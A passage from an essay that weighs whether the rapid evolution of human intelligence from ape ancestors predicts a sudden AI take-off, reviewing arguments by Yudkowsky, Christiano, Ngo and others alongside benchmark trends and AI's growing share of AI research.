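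2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations

to do so in a population of *N*. For *s* = 0.03 and *N* = 500,000, that is 875 generations. If the advantages had shrunk towards zero, evolution would nearly have stopped. But this puts a floor under the reproductive advantage of each mutation, not under its effect on intelligence.

### The newer version needs no sudden change in brains

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restate the argument. They accept that our ancestors' brains changed gradually, getting "slightly bigger and slightly better, one step at a time", but say the results leapt. They compare this to a nuclear reactor, where a little more uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing. The accumulation of culture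 has a threshold of the same mathematical kind.

This version is easier to reconcile with the fossils, because no known hominin had twice the brain volume of its most plausible predecessor. It also differs in emphasis from Yudkowsky's 2013 view that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees was "almost certainly algorithmic". The website describes the human brain as basically a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware.

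Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows what took humans over the threshold, so nobody can tell how close AI is to one. They think a model three or four times larger might be enough, or AI might need a new design and a decade of research. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on the same website, adds that nobody could have predicted from primate brains alone which primates would reach the Moon.

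The uncertainty is real, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a believer in thresholds can always say that the important one is still ahead. According to the website itself, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That 1,200-fold increase equals more than five successive increases of 3.5 times. The models improved greatly, but none of these increases opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people.

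### Brains or culture

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding says he thinks people who make this argument credit brains with what culture did. He accepts that individual humans are better than chimpanzees at a wide range of mental tasks, but sees two larger differences: symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology. In his view, humans went from having neither to having both, which can happen only once. AI may improve on our physics, for example, but it can't repeat the step from no physics to some. He also points out that most of this change came between early humans and people today, not between chimpanzees and early humans.

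The timing supports him, because people went from foraging to spaceflight without their brains getting larger. If we compare an astronaut with a chimpanzee, we credit biology with thousands of years of accumulated invention. But "from nothing" is an overstatement, because chimpanzees and even bumblebees can learn from others what they would probably not invent alone.

Yudkowsky had considered this objection in 2013. He agreed that larger populations and better communication deserve some of the credit along with better brains, and that a one-time gain from sharing knowledge would be poor evidence for further leaps. But he doubted that culture alone was enough, because chimpanzees that could transfer their skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years.

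He also suggested that humans may have made only a small start on sharing knowledge. We pass on skills slowly through speech and writing, while an AI system could copy itself along with everything it has learned. But going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little may multiply a society's achievements far more than going from a little to almost perfect accumulation. The printing press is some evidence that better sharing can still bring gains long after knowledge first begins to accumulate. The size of the possible gain remains a guess, because none of this evidence measures it.

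Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes the cultural objection more specific in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution passes on genes, but an animal learns most of what it knows during its life, and before culture nearly all of that learning died with it. Culture let people pass on what they learned, so human knowledge could grow much faster than genes allowed. AI developers already keep what a system learns in training and can copy it exactly, so the next small improvement can't cause a similar jump by preserving learning that used to be lost.

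Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. They say in *If Anyone Builds It* that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. But they suggest that weak long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be limiting AI, and that something may "click" once developers fix these problems. If correct, this is a good answer to Pope. A system that forgets what it worked out in each task wastes learning much as animals did before culture, and saving that learning could bring a rapid gain. The gain would probably still be smaller than the human one, since these systems already start with much of what people have written down.

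Making a mind larger may also have different effects from adding more minds. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky points out that four chimpanzees can't replace one human, although their combined brain size is about the same. Likewise, a thousand scientists who talk to one another may achieve less than a single mind that had read all their papers. He concludes that human experience may be a poor guide to what one very large AI could do, because humans have always needed many people to solve large problems. The chimpanzee example is persuasive, but it doesn't show that increasing brain size far beyond ours would continue to bring such gains.

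### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputes the comparison between evolution and engineering in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argues that chimpanzees are bad at science because evolution was not selecting for scientific ability. Their survival depends on other things, so simple changes could plausibly make them much better at technology or at building up culture. Evolution improves reproductive success gradually, but abilities that it isn't directly selecting for can change very fast. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

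Christiano still expects the change to be fast by ordinary standards. In a written discussion of the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky quotes Christiano's definition of a slow take-off, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

AI Impacts makes the same objection and infers that if evolution had selected for the things humans excel at, it could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. *Homo naledi*, with a braincase of about 500 cc, might be a partial example if Fuentes and colleagues are right about its behaviour. AI Impacts also doubts that humans were disproportionately better than earlier hominins at what evolution was selecting for, which was prospering physically and socially in the short term.

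Yudkowsky replied in the 2021 discussion that the human case is evidence about minds, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection added a limited number of genes to an animal adapted to a chimpanzee's way of life, and the resulting animal could also do nuclear physics. He concluded that there must be small changes to a mind that greatly widen what it can do. In his view, Christiano has no model of how AI will improve, but notices that the circumstances are different and defaults to assuming that progress is smooth.

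Yudkowsky is right that a difference in circumstances doesn't establish smooth progress. But his reply depends heavily on what counts as "small." The genetic evidence suggests that many changes contributed over some 300,000 generations, which looks more like his cascade than a last gear.

He also asks why no chimpanzees got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Part of the answer is that, as Darwin pointed out, the intermediate species are extinct. If the hominins that made increasingly complex stone tools were still alive, the gap in achievement would look much less abrupt. A late acceleration would still need explaining, but much of it happened within our own species.

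In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thinks Christiano's argument depends on two claims. One is that chimpanzees could have become much better at accumulating culture through simple changes that evolution had not produced. The other is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. Ngo gave the first claim a probability of 50 per cent and the second 30 per cent.

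His doubts about chimpanzees come from considering why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave a 40 per cent chance that the main reason is that culture is of little use until an animal's other abilities are good enough, which would be a real threshold. He gave a 45 per cent chance that evolution failed to select for culture even though it would have been useful. This could happen because language, for example, helps nobody until others understand it. He gave the remaining 15 per cent to the necessary skills being very complicated.

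His doubts about people are more relevant to AI. Researchers can spend years improving one approach while neglecting a simple idea that would work better, much as travellers carried heavy suitcases for decades before wheels became common. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the neglected idea may bring a large gain at once when somebody finally tries it. A related problem appeared in Tryon's experiment, where selecting rats for success in one maze did not make them better learners in general. AI developers who aim for high scores on particular tests may also neglect abilities that the tests don't measure.

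Evolution didn't select for scientific ability, but AI developers can notice when a useful ability is missing and work on it, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. Ngo himself moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast take-off, because he considers the arguments speculative and thinks they cover only a small part of the question.

He also gave a reason to expect fewer thresholds with AI. In a discussion between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he argued that people will fill in for whatever AI systems can't yet do, so a system that lacks one important ability can still be useful. Early humans had no such helpers. If another intelligent species had been there to teach them, they would have developed culture more gradually. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but he expects AI to have little effect on the economy until it is powerful enough to bypass people altogether.

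*Foom & Doom 1* makes a more recent argument for leaps that relies less on the speed of human evolution. It argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that AI researchers have not yet discovered, and that a system built on it would need surprisingly little computing power to train. It cites the human brain as proof that such a thing can exist. The brain does prove that general intelligence is possible, but not that the principle behind it is simple or that one discovery would be enough to reproduce it. AI Impacts also points out that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities in technology remain rare.

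### Why we find ourselves in an intelligent lineage

Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must belong to a lineage in which it did. Phil Goetz argued in an online comment that this weakens the evidence from our rapid rise. Conditions may have briefly favoured intelligence in one lineage, ours. Our history would then show that a rapid rise can happen, not that evolution generally produces one.

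The comparison with other animals supports Goetz. Elephants, dolphins, crows and parrots all evolved much larger brains relative to their body size, and none of them developed technology like ours. Anyone who looked only at hominins would conclude that brain growth leads to civilisation, because they would be studying the one lineage in which civilisation followed.

This effect has limits as an explanation. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) analysed it in a paper that Yudkowsky summarises with a story about locks. Many people each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes longer than five hours on average. A few people open them all by luck. They typically spend about as long on a lock that takes ten hours on average as on one that takes a hundred, because anyone who spends much longer on a lock runs out of time.

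The same reasoning applies to evolutionary steps so unlikely that most planets never complete them. On the planets where intelligent life appears, such steps should be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history. With five of them in the Earth's 4.5 billion years, the average interval would be 750 million years. The chance that a given step took less than seven million years, roughly the time since our lineage split from the chimpanzee's, is

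1 − (1 − 7/4,500)^5

or about 0.8 per cent. So the path from an ape to a human probably didn't include a step of that kind, assuming the step could begin only after the split. Yudkowsky concludes that any astronomically unlikely step was probably much earlier, before animals like mice. This makes human intelligence look less like an extraordinary stroke of luck, but it says nothing about whether progress along the path was smooth.

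### From brain size to computing power

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson uses the gap between humans and chimpanzees to roughly estimate how many times more "effective computing" it takes to train an AI system that can do all the mental work people do than one that can do a fifth of it. Effective computing counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, so a method that needs half as many calculations for the same result doubles it. Davidson combines this ratio with a forecast of how fast effective computing will grow to estimate how long the transition between the two systems will take. A reader's comment at Astral Codex Ten (2023) quotes his estimate as about three years.

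Animals are one source of evidence for the ratio, as a simple calculation illustrates. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. If a model three times as large also learns from three times as much data, its training takes nine times as much computing. The neuron ratio could be anywhere from 2.2 to 3.5, so the increase in computing could be between 5 and 12 times. If developers increased effective computing tenfold each year, they would cross a gap of this size in about a year.

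The calculation assumes most of what the critics dispute. If better algorithms also separate humans from chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky argued in 2013, the true ratio in effective computing is larger than the neuron counts suggest. If culture produced much of the difference, extra computing for one system would have to make up for thousands of years of shared invention, unless the system inherits the results, as today's AI does. A chimpanzee is also a poor model of an AI that can do a fifth of human work, since chimpanzees can't do most jobs at all and current AI is far better at mathematics than at handling unfamiliar objects. The animal evidence makes a short transition conceivable but isn't a reliable basis for a forecast.

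AI Impacts has another objection to using brain size to predict a leap in AI. If more hardware brings outsized gains, developers have a strong incentive to use as much as they can from the beginning. They would then make those gains gradually, leaving no large one for the end. A large late gain would require a sudden new opportunity to use more computing, such as a much better algorithm.

### Has AI progressed in leaps?

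The longest record comes from chess. Vinding notes that more than four decades passed between the first computer victory over a human novice and the defeat of the world champion in 1997, while available computing power grew about a millionfold. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, a beginner has about 300 points and the best human rating is 2,882. Vinding cites an estimate of around 3,600 for perfect play. Computers took a long time to cross the human range, and there was comparatively little room above it. But chess is a narrow game with a ceiling, and science may have no ceiling near human ability.

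Progress was still uneven at times. In one series of computer chess ratings, AI Impacts identifies a discontinuity in 2007 equal to a little over five years of progress at the earlier rate.

The broadest measure of general AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. The table uses scores from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Scores differ slightly between editions of the index.

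| Model with the best score | Date | Index | Average rise since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 points a year |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 points a year |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 points a year |

*AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. This is a lasting change in speed rather than a jump.

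The table also puts an upper limit on the size of any single step. The biggest rise from one row to the next is 17 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and other models came out in between. If one model had supplied all 17 points, the step would equal about 1.1 years of progress at the rate since April 2024, or just over two years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts finds that steps of more than about ten years are rare in technology, and this one would be far smaller. Two years of progress is a lot in AI, but the index shows nothing like a sudden move from chimpanzee to human.

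Single tests look very different. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test (*ARC-AGI-3*). In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent (*Claude Opus 5*). In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working information (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

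Only scores from the standard software can be compared fairly over time. They rose by about 30 points in the four months to July, then by another 32.5 points in about six weeks. At the earlier rate, the second gain would have taken more than four months, so scores jumped about three months ahead of the trend. The earlier rise from almost nothing had no established trend to break, though it looks more dramatic. When a task requires several abilities at once, scores can also stay near zero while each ability improves steadily.

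This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by a threshold, because continuous improvement produced an abrupt practical result. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they make the same point about METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. They accept that METR's results have followed a fairly smooth exponential curve, but deny that smooth growth must have mild effects. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR now considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so the measure is a poor test of whether the newest models have broken the trend.

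So far, the index fits Christiano's expectation better than Yudkowsky's. This is only modest evidence against Yudkowsky, because he thinks the greatest danger begins when AI can do AI research, and neither side expected that stage to be complete by now. An index that averages many tests would also tend to hide a sudden gain in one important ability. Like test scores for animals, its points have no natural unit, so equal rises need not mean equal gains in intelligence.

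### When AI does the research

Evolution made hominins cleverer, but the hominins did not redesign their own brains. AI could take part in its own improvement, and this is the most important way in which its history might differ from ours. *Hard takeoff* gives the basic mathematics. If the researchers' ability stays constant, the level of AI, *y*, rises in a straight line:

*y* = *m* × *t*

Here *t* is time and *m* is the rate of progress. If AI does the research and its speed depends on its own level, the growth rate is *m* × *y*, which gives exponential growth:

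*y* = e^(*m* × *t*)

Yudkowsky thinks such a loop will probably either fade out or become extremely fast, because steady growth at a pace comfortable for humans would require the difficulty of research to increase at just the right rate. A commenter replied that the equation doesn't separate fast growth from slow, since *m* can have any value. With *m* at 0.02 per year, AI's level doubles every 35 years, and with *m* at 2 it doubles about every four months. The commenter is right about the equation, but only evidence can show whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it.

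Yudkowsky illustrated the importance of small differences with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It doubled this slowly only because a few of the neutrons came from later decays. If the immediately released neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. He said he was not claiming that AI would behave like uranium. Progress could also fizzle out if each further gain required many times more work than the last.

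Hanson was sceptical that a self-improving project would get far ahead of everyone else. In the 2008 debate he cited Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built computer tools to help it build better tools. The team gave a famous demonstration in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky replies that an AI could improve the system that does the thinking, whereas a mouse doesn't change its user's brain.

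Hanson also argued that innovations now spread more easily between competitors. Hominins could not pass a useful gene to chimpanzees, but a laboratory can copy a rival's idea or hire its staff. This makes it less likely that one AI system will get far ahead of all the others, but it does not prevent AI as a whole from advancing abruptly and may even speed up that advance.

AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common but rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else. It also points out that growth through such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it might look like one to people living through it.

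AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to rate the work.

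The increase from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is abrupt, but it measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go at most about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). A gain of that size would be hard to see in Epoch's index. A later Epoch estimate, using data up to 1 September 2026, finds that the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, much the same as before. Any effect on new models may also take months to appear, because the research comes first. The possible gain grows quickly as the human share shrinks. On the same assumptions, research would go up to ten times as fast if AI led 90 per cent of the work.

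OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had studied those questions rejected both results.
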